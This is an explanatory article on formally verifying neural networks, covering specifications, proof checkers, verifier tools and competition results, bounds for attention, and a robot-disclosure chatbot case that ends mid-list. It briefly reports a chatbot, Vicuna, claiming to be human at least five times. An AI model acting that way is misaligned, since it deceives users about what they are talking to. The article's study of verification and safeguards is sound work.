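# Formal verification of neural network behaviour and the lessons of symbolic AI

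## Specifications, proofs, neural networks and symbolic AI

Formal verification uses mathematical deduction to prove that a system satisfies a written specification in every case the specification covers. Chip designers use it routinely, and programmers have used it to find bugs and security holes, as Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry recount in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2017). Neural networks, the systems behind most current AI, are harder to verify, and networks that handle ordinary language are harder still. Researchers in symbolic AI faced a similar difficulty. They spent decades trying to write knowledge and meaning down in logic but failed to capture everyday language. Verification resembles their work because it also starts with somebody writing down what they mean in a formal language.

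### Writing down what a program must do

A formal language has a fixed grammar and a fixed meaning for each expression. Examples include arithmetic notation, programming languages and the languages of logic. English is not a formal language, because a sentence such as "the chicken is ready to eat" has two meanings and the rules of grammar don't determine which is intended. A specification is a statement in a formal language of what a system must or must not do.

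Take a function that receives two whole numbers, x and y, and must return the larger. Prevosto, in *ACSL Mini-Tutorial*, an introduction to a specification language for C programs, puts this as two conditions on the result r:

- r ≥ x and r ≥ y
- r = x or r = y

Both conditions are necessary. Without the second, a function that ignored its inputs and always returned the largest number the machine can store would pass. The guide to Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, gives a similar example. If the only condition on an absolute-value function is that its result must not be negative, a function that always returns 0 meets it.

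A function could satisfy both conditions and still overwrite unrelated data while it runs. A function that never finished would satisfy them trivially, since they apply only to a returned result, though ACSL also requires termination by default. Prevosto therefore calls this specification partial, and expects partial specifications to be the norm in practice. The difference between a formal specification and what its writers meant is called the specification gap, and it is far wider for a request in English than for a function that returns the larger of two numbers.

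### Testing and proof

A correct program for the task returns x if x > y and otherwise returns y. A second program subtracts y from x, returns x if the difference is positive, and otherwise returns y. The two agree in ordinary arithmetic, but many computers store a whole number in 32 bits, and the largest number that fits is 2,147,483,647. If x = 2,000,000,000 and y = −2,000,000,000, the difference is 4,000,000,000, which does not fit. In Java it wraps round to −294,967,296, so the second program returns y, the smaller number. A tester who tried thousands of pairs of everyday size would never see the fault.

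Trying every pair is impractical. There are 2⁶⁴ of them, about 18 billion billion, so testing them all at a billion a second would take about 585 years. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made the general point that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that Dijkstra knew of an exception, which is that testing every possible input is a proof when there are few enough inputs to do so.

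The first program can be proved correct in a few lines. If x > y, the program returns x, so r = x and r > y. Otherwise y ≥ x and the program returns y, so r = y and r ≥ x. In both cases r is at least as large as both numbers and equal to one of them. Every pair falls under one of these cases, so the proof covers all 2⁶⁴ pairs. The same argument fails for the subtraction program, because it would have to infer "x is not greater than y" from "the stored difference is not positive", and overflow makes that step invalid.

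### Why a small checker is enough

In formal verification, a proof is a finite series of steps, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier steps by one of a fixed list of rules. Finding a proof can take years, but a program called a proof checker can mechanically confirm that each step is an axiom or follows by one of the rules. The Lean project's textbook, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, treats finding and checking proofs as separate jobs for a computer. Lean is a programming language and proof assistant in which people or AI systems write mathematical statements and proofs, and a small program called the kernel checks every step.

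Lecture notes from MIT (2026) compare such a proof to a certificate in cryptography, a short object that anyone can check efficiently. For example, finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,633 takes some searching, but anyone given 89 and 97 can multiply them to check the answer, whether it came from a mathematician or a lucky guess. Likewise, a formal proof can come from someone careless or dishonest, or from a machine that nobody understands, and the checker will still reject a bad step. Only the checker needs to be trusted, and it is small enough for experts to study and for other people to rewrite from scratch.

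This matters now that machines write many of the proofs. In November 2026 Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers that dates from 1859. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recounts how mathematicians turned to con-leche, a checker he had just created, to find out whether the proof was valid. The checker comes with a proof of its own correctness.

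Checkers have bugs. In July 2026 Lean's kernel accepted a "disproof", written with AI assistance, of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem about sequences of whole numbers. The disproof exploited a bug in the kernel. A slightly outdated copy of nanoda, a second checker that another programmer had written independently, also accepted the disproof because of an unrelated bug. Lean's designer, de Moura (2026), reports in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the developers pushed a fix an hour after the bug report.

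Lawrence Paulson, one of the creators of the proof assistant Isabelle, was unimpressed by independent checkers. He wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Machine Logic, 2026) that he knew of no case where one had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. The postmortem, published two days later, contains a partial answer. A deliberate search with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity had found several more kernel mistakes, and nanoda caught all of them.

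By October Lean shipped with four additional checkers. One was con-leche, which Anthropic's model Claude wrote and proved consistent under Breitner's supervision. De Moura states in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that the proof assumes the underlying set theory is consistent and does not cover bugs in the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program.

A proof checker cannot determine whether a formal statement is the one its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3. Writing this in Lean with the type of natural numbers is a mistake, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts the text as a well-formed statement. The mistake does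 little harm here, because the statement is false and no correct checker will pass a proof of it. But a mistake that made the statement easier to prove would yield a valid proof of the wrong theorem, so a person still has to read the statement.

### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier must determine whether a property holds, which is harder than checking a finished proof. Seshia and colleagues describe its inputs as a model of the system, a model of the environment, and the property to verify. The output is yes or no, and a no usually comes with a counterexample, a case in which the system violates the property. A yes is only as reliable as the two models. If the environment model leaves out icy roads, a proof about a car's brakes doesn't show that they work on ice.

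A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always answers yes or no. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) defines both terms for neural networks. Its definition of soundness also covers negative answers, so every proof must be valid and every counterexample genuine. Its definition of completeness requires the algorithm to reach a proof or a counterexample in finite time for any network.

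A verifier can be sound without being complete. For example, a program that always answers "unknown" is sound but useless. Practical tools often fall between that extreme and completeness. According to Dafny's guide, when Dafny rejects a program, either the program violates its specification or the tool failed to find the proof, and it can be difficult to tell which. Soundness is the important property for safety, because an unsound verifier can certify a dangerous system, while an incomplete one at worst leaves its user where they started. Completeness is also less useful than it seems, because an answer guaranteed in finite time may still take centuries.

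"Sound" and "complete" have other uses in the literature. Prevosto calls a specification complete when any program that meets it would be satisfactory. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) calls a formula that describes a network sound if it covers all of the network's behaviour, and complete if it allows no behaviour that the network lacks.

### Neural networks and language models

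A neural network is a function from lists of numbers to lists of numbers. Unlike the program above, it is only partly written by a programmer, who fixes its general shape. Training then sets the constants, called weights, by adjusting them little by little until the outputs fit a large set of examples. Often those examples are the only available statement of what the network should do, and they cover a finite number of cases, whereas a specification would cover all of them.

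A neural network consists of units arranged in layers, which are applied one after another. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and a constant to get a number z, and applies a simple non-linear function to z. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs max(0, z), so negative numbers become 0 and the rest stay the same. *PEREGRiNN* (2020), which presents a verifier for ReLU networks, defines a layer as the function that takes a list of numbers y to max{Wy + b, 0}, where W is a table of weights and b is a list of constants.

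Three ReLU units are enough to compute the larger of two numbers:

$$\max(x, y) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - y) + \mathrm{ReLU}(y) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-y)$$

The last two terms always add up to y, and the first adds the amount, if any, by which x exceeds y. For x = 10 and y = 4, the sum is 6 + 4 − 0 = 10. In exact arithmetic, this network meets both of Prevosto's conditions.

Training rarely produces such exact weights. If it multiplied the first term by 0.99 instead of 1, the output for 10 and 4 would be 9.94, which is smaller than 10 and equal to neither input, so both conditions would fail. A looser specification could require the output to be within 0.1 of the larger number whenever both inputs are between 0 and 10. The network satisfies this, because its error is 0.01 × (x − y) when x is larger and zero otherwise, and x − y cannot exceed 10. Specifications for networks tend to have this form, with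 a tolerance and a bounded region of inputs. A person can do the algebra for three units, but a network with millions of weights requires a verifier.

Computers round numbers, and the same network can give slightly different results on different hardware. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that a proof about the theoretical network, which assumes exact arithmetic, may therefore not hold for the deployed one. It describes a network that flips its classifications in a particular deployment environment.

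A language model is a neural network that works on text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, and the network computes on numbers that stand for them. Its output is a probability for every token in the vocabulary, as the candidate to come next. After "The larger of 3 and 5 is", a good model might give the token "5" a probability of 0.97 and spread the remaining 0.03 over everything else. To write a reply, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The probability of a whole reply made up of tokens t₁ to tₙ is a product:

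$$P(t_1, \dots, t_n \mid \text{prompt}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(t_i \mid \text{prompt}, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

A language model is a well-defined mathematical object, a rule that assigns probabilities, so in principle one can prove theorems about it. Testing it on every prompt is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ prompts of just ten tokens.

Writing the specification is the harder part. Two lines of logic defined "the larger of two numbers" fairly well, but it is hard to see how to do the same for "a truthful answer" or "a reply that helps nobody commit a crime". Seshia and colleagues thought that specifying a learned component was hard in general, and "perhaps even impossible" where the task involves a version of the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation. They advised specifying the whole system instead. For example, one can require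 a self-driving car to keep a minimum distance from every other object without specifying how its network recognises a pedestrian. This works well when the harm is a collision, but it helps less when the system's product is the text itself.

### Symbolic AI

People tried to capture ordinary meaning in formal terms long before language models existed. Symbolic AI is AI built from hand-written symbols, rules and logic. A programmer might write that if x is a parent of y and y is a parent of z, then x is a grandparent of z, and the program would apply such rules to derive new facts from old ones. One early success, the Logic Theorist of the 1950s, proved theorems of logic, and one of its makers, Herbert Simon, speculated in 1963 that this style of program could reach human-level intelligence. The philosopher John Haugeland named the approach "good old-fashioned AI", or GOFAI, in a 1985 book.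 Pagondiotis, in *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, an interview with Haugeland, introduces the term as a name for what was then the dominant approach. Boden (2014), in *GOFAI*, warns against treating it as a synonym for AI, which also includes neural networks, under the older name of connectionism. Symbolic programs appeal to anyone interested in proof because their rules are already in a formal language and a person can read them. The difficulty was writing enough of the right rules to cover what people ordinarily say.

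Anyone who wants a guarantee about a neural network faces three questions. Can people specify the behaviour they want in a formal language? Can a verifier check the network against that specification? What happens when the behaviour consists of ordinary language?

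## How a neural network is proved to satisfy a specification

Nearly every specification that researchers verify for neural networks has the same form. It names a region of inputs and a region of acceptable outputs, and the network satisfies it if every input in the region gives an acceptable output. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write the problem as

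$$\forall x \in \mathbb{R}^m : \; P(x) \Rightarrow Q(f(x))$$

Here f is the network and its input x is a list of m numbers. P(x) means that x lies in the input region, and Q(f(x)) means that the output is acceptable. A verifier either finds a counterexample, an x for which P(x) is true and Q(f(x)) is false, or proves that none exists.

Robustness is the most familiar property of this kind. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph as a dog. P allows every pixel to change by up to a small amount ε, and Q requires "dog" to keep the highest score. Researchers became interested in robustness after Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that changes too small for a person to notice could alter an accurate network's label. Even a tiny region around one photograph contains too many images to test one by one.

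### A network small enough to verify by hand

Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1, two ReLU units and one output:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2$$

The property to prove is that y is at most 1.5. It holds because y is the absolute value of x and never exceeds 1. A verifier has to prove it by a method that also works on networks nobody can understand at a glance.

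Interval bounds are the simplest such method. The verifier works forward one layer at a time, recording the lowest and highest value each quantity could take. Since x lies between −1 and 1, so does −x. ReLU turns negative numbers into 0, so h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1, and their sum y lies between 0 and 2. An upper bound of 2 doesn't prove that y stays below 1.5, but it isn't a counterexample either. In fact y can't reach 2, because h₁ equals 1 only at x = 1 and h₂ equals 1 only at x = −1. The bound is too loose because the method treats h₁ and h₂ as if they could vary independently, when both depend on the same x.

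One remedy is to split the region at x = 0. If x is between 0 and 1, then h₁ = x and h₂ = 0, so y is at most 1. If x is between −1 and 0, then h₁ = 0 and h₂ = −x, so y is again at most 1. Every input is in one of the two halves, so the property holds.

Linear bounds give the same answer with no split. Between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU(x) is flat until it reaches the origin and then climbs to 1. The straight line joining its two ends, (x + 1)/2, never goes below it. In the same way, ReLU(−x) is never more than (1 − x)/2. Adding the two lines gives

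$$y \;\le\; \frac{x+1}{2} + \frac{1-x}{2} \;=\; 1$$

The x cancels. This works because each bound is still a function of x, whereas an interval is only a pair of numbers.

### Solving by cases: Reluplex and ACAS Xu

Reluplex, which Katz, Barrett and colleagues published in 2017, is a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver for neural networks. An SMT solver determines whether any values satisfy all of a list of constraints. To prove that y is at most 1.5 whenever x is between −1 and 1, the user has the solver look for a counterexample, which is an x in that range for which the network's equations hold and y is greater than 1.5. If no such x exists, the property is true.

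The equation for each ReLU unit is difficult to handle because it contains an "or". For the first unit, either x ≥ 0 and h₁ = x, or x ≤ 0 and h₁ = 0. Once the solver has fixed one case for every unit, only linear equations and inequalities remain, which the simplex method, a standard algorithm from the 1940s, can handle. Two units give four combinations. If both units are on, or both are off, x and y must be 0. The other two combinations are the two halves of the split at x = 0. y cannot exceed 1.5 in any of the four.

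Each additional unit can double the number of combinations, so a network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoids checking most of them by delaying the split into cases. It runs the simplex method while allowing some units to violate the ReLU rule temporarily, then tries to repair them one by one. It splits a unit into cases only when the repairs keep failing.

Its creators tried it on the 45 neural networks of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, and these networks have been a standard test ever since. Each has 300 ReLU units in six layers. The five inputs describe an encounter with another aircraft (its distance, the angles and the speeds), and the five outputs are scores for the possible advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that the engineers who designed the system wrote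 properties for it. One is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. A specification expresses this as a range for each of the five inputs and a condition on the output.

Verifying these properties originally took anywhere from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that three tools can now each solve all 186 pairs of network and property in the benchmark, with a limit of 116 seconds per pair. They proved that the property holds for 139 pairs and found counterexamples for the other 47, each a specific set of measurements for which the network breaks the property.

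### CROWN and branch and bound

CROWN, from 2018, extends the linear bounds of the worked example to whole networks. Suppose the input z of a ReLU unit lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. Then

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l} \qquad \text{for any } \alpha \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

With l = −1 and u = 1, the upper line is the (z + 1)/2 used above. CROWN works backwards from the output, replacing every unit with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of the weight attached to it, until it has a linear function of the network's inputs. The maximum of that function over a box is easy to find, because each input can be set to whichever end of its range makes the result larger. Most of the computation is matrix multiplication, which suits graphics processors.

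The choice of α affects how tight the lower bound is. In the worked example, setting α to 1 for both units gives y ≥ x − x = 0, which is exact. Setting it to 1 for h₁ and 0 for h₂ gives y ≥ x, which guarantees only that y is at least −1. A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts all the α values step by step to tighten the final bound.

CROWN is sound but not complete. The gaps between its lines and the true ReLU add up over many layers until the bound is too loose to prove anything. Branch and bound tightens the bound by splitting the problem into cases. The verifier first computes a bound. If that doesn't settle the property, it picks a unit whose input z could have either sign and creates two subproblems, one with z ≥ 0 and one with z ≤ 0. That unit is exactly linear in each subproblem, so its gap disappears. The verifier then bounds both subproblems and keeps splitting any that remain unsettled.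 α,β-CROWN, the leading tool, works this way, and the β refers to its method of including the split conditions in the bounds.

For a ReLU network the process must end, because the network has a finite number of units to split. The number of subproblems can double with every split, but good bounds close most branches early. A unit whose input cannot change sign anywhere in the region needs no split. A verifier can also split the input region, as in the example at x = 0. This works well when there are few inputs.

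The time needed to verify a network depends on how the network is written as well as on what it computes. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a program called ReluSplitter that rewrites a network so that more of its units can change sign. The new network computes the same function but is harder to verify.

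### Why the problem is NP-complete

Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. The problem is in NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions can be checked quickly, because checking a counterexample takes one run of the network. Being NP-complete also means that a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every other problem in NP.

One way to show this is to disguise a well-known NP-complete problem as a neural network. In 3-SAT, the task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses, such as "a or not b or c". Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The unit

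$$\mathrm{ReLU}(b - a - c)$$

outputs 1 if a and c are false and b is true, which is the only way to break that clause, and 0 otherwise. With one such unit for each clause, let y₁ be 1 minus the sum of their outputs. It reaches 1 only when the values satisfy every clause.

The inputs of a network can also be fractions, so the network has to rule those out. For each variable, add the expression

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2a - 1)$$

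which is 0 when a is 0 or 1 and positive anywhere in between. Let y₂ be the sum of these expressions. Now ask a verifier whether any input gives y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0. If it finds one, that input solves the 3-SAT problem. If it proves that there is none, the problem has no solution. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore be fast on 3-SAT.

In October 2026 an OpenAI system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT takes exponential time, as Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The encoding above therefore no longer implies that verification takes exponential time in the worst case, but the problem is still NP-complete, and nobody has a polynomial-time algorithm for it.

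NP-completeness describes the hardest cases, and a particular network may be much easier to verify. VNN-COMP includes a benchmark of 100 random 3-SAT problems, each with up to 100 variables, encoded as networks in much this way. Four tools solved all of them in 2026.

### What verifiers can do now

VNN-COMP is an annual competition that has compared neural network verifiers since 2020. A task consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and related tasks make up a benchmark. The organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and a timeout or an "unknown" scores nothing. The organisers then scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100. Most tasks have no known answer in advance, so when tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce a counterexample. It is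 judged correct if the counterexample does violate the property.

In 2025 α,β-CROWN won the main track with 1,566.9 points out of 1,600. NeuralSAT, which combines SMT-style search with bounds, came second with 1,430.2, and PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, was third with 1,228.4. In July 2026 α,β-CROWN won again, with 2,344.0 out of 2,400. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track.

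Vibecheck was the surprise runner-up in 2026, scoring 2,278.6 to PyRAT's 1,813.6. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The organisers marked none of its main-track answers as wrong, compared with one for α,β-CROWN and 94 for NeuralSAT.

The networks range from a few hundred parameters to 138 million, but the number of parameters does not reliably predict how hard they are to verify. The table shows how many tasks α,β-CROWN solved, by proof or counterexample, on six of the benchmarks, according to Kaulen et al. and Ladner et al. The tasks in several benchmarks changed between the two years, so small differences mean little.

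| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Property | Solved in 2025 | Solved in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU | 275 | 6 | A controller keeps a simulated quadrotor stable | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | The label survives small changes to the image | 125 of 200 | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | The label survives small changes to the image | 129 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
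| TLL Verify Bench | 17,000–67 million | 2 | The output stays on one side of a given number | 32 of 32 | 32 of 32 |
| cGAN | 500,000–68 million | 5 | A generated image shows a vehicle at about the requested distance | 21 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | The label survives changes to chosen pixels | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 |

Some of the largest networks have only two or five inputs. A verifier can cut a two-dimensional input region into small squares and bound the network's output on each one separately, however many parameters the network has, but this approach is infeasible with thousands of inputs.

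VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014, has many parameters and many inputs, but the 18 properties it was tested on are narrow. Each concerns whether changes to chosen pixels in a particular photograph can alter the label. Some let a single pixel change, while others let all 150,528 input values change at once. In 2025 α,β-CROWN proved 17 of the properties and refuted one, and in 2026 it proved all 18. The proofs cover only the images that these 18 sets of allowed changes can produce, so they don't show that VGG-16 can recognise a kind of object, such as a dog, in general.

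α,β-CROWN solved only around 62% of the vision transformer tasks, even though these networks are about two thousand times smaller than VGG-16. The vision transformers use the same kind of architecture as language models, but the benchmark's creators cut them down to two or three layers with three attention heads each. The reduced networks classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Each property allows every input value to change by 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale. The 62% is a success rate on hard cases, because the creators left out images that basic CROWN could handle easily.

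Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 of these tasks in 2026. That would be a big advance, but the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers, its creators warn, because they also removed the images for which they could find a counterexample. A program that always answered "proved" would probably get 200 out of 200 too. On CIFAR-100, where the creators deliberately kept some images with counterexamples, ACT solved 24.5% of the tasks.

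Verifiers sometimes claim to have proved properties that are false. In 2025 one benchmark consisted entirely of properties with well-hidden counterexamples, so any reported proof probably meant a bug. CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, reported 18 proofs, and NeuralSAT reported 12. For now, users usually have to trust the whole verifier. One solution is to have the verifier write out a proof that a small checker can check, as with Lean, which Ladner and colleagues name as a longer-term goal for the competition.

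Training networks with verification in mind also helps. For the 2026 competition, Kaulen trained six image classifiers in this way and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. About 5% of the 60,000 runs timed out. One classifier labelled 83.5% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and for 66.0% the verifier could also prove that no change of up to 2/255 would alter the label. For changes of up to 8/255, a network with the same design labelled 57.2% correctly, and the verifier could prove that the label would not change for 35.5%. The stronger guarantee came with lower accuracy.

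### Bounding attention

Language models are transformers, so verifying them means bounding attention, the operation by which each token draws on other tokens. An attention head computes a list of numbers called a query for the current token, and a key and a value for every token it can look at. Multiplying the query by each key gives a score s_j. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

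$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_{r=1}^{K} e^{s_r}}$$

An attention head outputs the average of the values, using softmax weights computed from the products of queries and keys. Splitting a ReLU into two cases makes it exactly linear in each, but no finite number of cases makes softmax or the product of a query and a key exactly linear.

*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) solves one part of this exactly. Given a lower and an upper limit for each score, a verifier needs the lowest possible weighted average of some fixed numbers c_j. The paper proves that the minimum always occurs with every score at one of its limits, which leaves 2^K combinations for K tokens. It also proves that the tokens with the smallest c_j should get their highest scores and the rest their lowest. After sorting the tokens by c_j, the verifier therefore has to check only K + 1 possible cutoffs between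 the two groups. For 16 tokens, that means 17 candidates instead of 65,536.

For example, suppose two tokens have the numbers 0 and 1, and both scores can range from 0 to 1. The average is lowest when the token worth 0 has score 1 and the other has score 0, and it then equals 1/(1 + e) (about 0.27).

The improvement can be large. In tests of small attention networks on handwritten digits, each pixel could change by up to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the task was to tell 0 from 1, CROWN certified 20.3% of the images that the network classified correctly, and the new method certified 77.8%. With all ten digits, both methods certified very few images (0.1% and 1.2%).

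The paper also shows that better softmax bounds will not be enough, because no sound method that uses only the separate limits of each score can improve on this one. Further progress has to use information about how the scores change together or how they relate to the values.

Ataei (2026) takes that route in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*. Ataei attributes the difficulty of verifying transformers to the product of the query and the keys, whereas Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi attribute it to softmax. An algorithm can find the exact worst case in polynomial time if the query is fixed, but the problem is NP-hard, even with just two tokens, if the query can also vary and each token ranges over a box. Ataei's method tracks the query-key products jointly instead of bounding one operation at a time. Its error shrinks with the square of the allowed change, so halving that change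 cuts the error to about a quarter.

Ataei tested the method on all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Its bounds were tighter than CROWN's on every head, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. Each bound covers a single head, with changes applied directly to the head's numerical inputs. A guarantee about the model's output would have to carry such bounds through 12 layers, each with 12 heads, normalisation steps and a further network after the heads. Even that guarantee would cover changes to lists of numbers rather than changes to sentences.

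### Real numbers and floating-point arithmetic

Most of these proofs assume exact arithmetic, but deployed networks use floating-point arithmetic, where rounding depends on the order of operations and can differ between machines. At the 2025 competition, the organisers found counterexamples that broke a property on one machine and satisfied it on another, so they published two sets of scores. One required an exact violation and the other allowed a tolerance of one millionth. The choice changed the winner on the CIFAR-100 benchmark, which had 200 tasks. NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, reported 190 proofs and came first under the exact rule with 100 points. But α,β-CROWN received credit for 29 counterexamples on the same tasks, so at least 19 tasks must have counted as both proved and refuted. With the tolerance, the organisers marked 19 of NNV's answers as wrong and its score fell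 to 0. It is unclear from the scores alone whether rounding or a bug in NNV was to blame.

The 2026 rules are stricter. A counterexample's input must lie exactly inside the region, and the organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of the software. If the output violates the property exactly, the organisers reject a rival tool's claim to have proved the property. If the output violates it only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still gets its points, but the rival's claim stands. Ladner and colleagues concede that these rules make the results reproducible but do not settle what counts as a valid counterexample on other systems.

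A verifier can also allow for rounding in its bounds. PyRAT's developers state that its bounds remain valid for floating-point arithmetic when it runs on an ordinary processor, and Ataei adds an explicit allowance for rounding. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi prove their method sound for real numbers but ran their main experiments in ordinary floating point.

Rounding errors are more likely to invalidate a proof when its margin is small. In the worked example, the verifier proved that y is at most 1 when the property only required 1.5, and rounding errors in such a small network cannot exceed that margin of 0.5. Many proofs about large networks have much smaller margins. Someone could also design a network to exploit differences in rounding, as *No Soundness in the Real World* does. The safest proof is therefore about the deployed program on the deployed hardware, and it has to be redone if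 either changes.

### The specification language

A verifier can only prove properties that its users can express in its specification format. The competition uses a format called VNN-LIB, and Cordeiro and colleagues found serious faults in its first version. A specification could refer to only one network at a time, and not to the units inside it. The format had no formally defined grammar or meaning, so there was no rigorous way to check that a tool interpreted a specification correctly. Specifications could also be very long. The robustness condition takes one line of mathematics, but took a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB for a network with 792 inputs.

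Users found ways around these limits. One benchmark, for networks that plan the flow of electricity through a power grid, has properties involving sines and cosines, which the format could not express. Its creators therefore added the grid's equations to the network as extra layers and specified a simple limit on the result. This works, but it hides part of the specification inside the network being verified, and a mistake in the extra layers would be easy to miss.

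VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, fixes much of this. It has a formal grammar and strict types, and it supports non-linear operations and several networks in one specification. A user can now compare two networks, or one network's outputs for two inputs. All 24 benchmarks in the main track of the 2026 competition came with a version in the new format, and four others used only that format. One of those four tests the ACAS Xu networks for monotonicity, the property that an output moves in only one direction as an input increases. Four tools found counterexamples to all 50 of its properties.

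Cordeiro and colleagues also describe two higher-level languages, CAISAR and Vehicle, in which a user can define robustness once and apply it to a whole dataset. A program then translates the definition into the separate tasks that a verifier needs.

Better specification languages don't solve the problem of choosing the region of inputs to verify. Ideally a specification would cover every input the network will receive in use and no others. The ACAS Xu engineers could come close because their inputs were distances, angles and speeds, and "directly ahead and approaching" translates into a few ranges of these. "A photograph of a pedestrian" doesn't translate into ranges of pixel values in the same way. Researchers instead verify the network on a small region around each photograph in a dataset, which leaves out nearly every photograph a car's camera will take.

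## What a proof about vectors says about sentences

The small region around a photograph at least contains only slightly altered versions of the same picture, and a person would give them all the same label.

Text has no equivalent, because a word, unlike a pixel, can't change by a tiny amount. The neighbours of "Are you a robot?" are strings such as "Are you a robt?" and "Are you a rowboat?", with nothing in between. Both differ from the original by only a letter or two, but only the first keeps its meaning.

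Networks that process text represent words or sentences as lists of numbers called embeddings. These numbers can vary continuously, so a verifier can check a small region around a sentence's embedding just as it would for an image. But it is hard to know which sentences the region represents, because most points in the space are not the embedding of any sentence, and there is no general way to turn a point back into text. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (2025) points out that a small region around one sentence may contain no other sentence. Such a region may also contain a sentence with a different meaning. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, call this mismatch between regions and sentences the embedding gap.

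The gap also exists outside language. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a system as an embedding function, a network, and a function that turns the network's output into an answer. People want to prove something about the whole system, but a verifier only proves a property of the network, so a further argument has to connect the two. That argument is easy for ACAS Xu, because the embedding only rescales physical measurements. For sentences, it would need a precise account of which sentences mean the same thing. Casadio and colleagues think no perfect embedding function will exist, since nobody can compute similarity of meaning in general.

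*Verifiable but Not Predictable* (2026) tested whether a sentence's embedding is a weighted sum of the embeddings of the separate claims it makes. In a pilot with 48 sentences, the claims left almost all of the sentence's embedding unexplained. The residual was 0.94 with one embedding model and 0.9999 with another, where 1 would mean that the claims explained nothing. A simple shape in the embedding space is therefore unlikely to match the set of all sentences that make a given claim.

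### A chatbot that must admit to being a robot

Casadio and colleagues consider a chatbot that must tell users that it is a machine whenever they ask, as recent EU legislation requires. Users can ask in countless ways, such as "Am I speaking with a person?" or "Aren't you a chatbot?", and the system has to recognise them all.

They first instructed Vicuna, an open chatbot from 2023, to give a fixed reply to questions about whether it was a robot. It scored about 55% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed questions and false alarms, and it claimed to be human at least five times. A current model would probably do much better, but it still wouldn't come with a proof. The researchers therefore propose a small separate classifier that screens each message and sends these questions to a tightly controlled, rule-based system.

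Their data came from R-U-A-Robot, a collection of 6,800 messages. They counted ambiguous messages as questions about being a robot, to be on the safe side, which made half the collection positive. A second dataset has 2,917 medical and non-medical questions, for a chatbot that must not give medical advice. The method has five steps:

1. **Generate variants of each question.** Simple rules introduce typing errors ("Are you a ronot?") or drop, repeat and reorder words. A language model rewrites whole sentences.
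2. **Embed them.** Sentence-BERT, a network trained to give similar sentences similar embeddings, converts the question and its variants into vectors. The classifier receives 30 numbers for each sentence.
3. **Enclose them in a box.** For each of the 30 numbers, the box runs from the lowest value among the variants to the highest.
4. **Train on the box.** The training algorithm searches the box for points that the classifier gets badly wrong and adjusts the weights to correct them.
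5. **Verify the box.** A verifier tries to prove that the classifier gives every point in the box the label "asks about being a robot".

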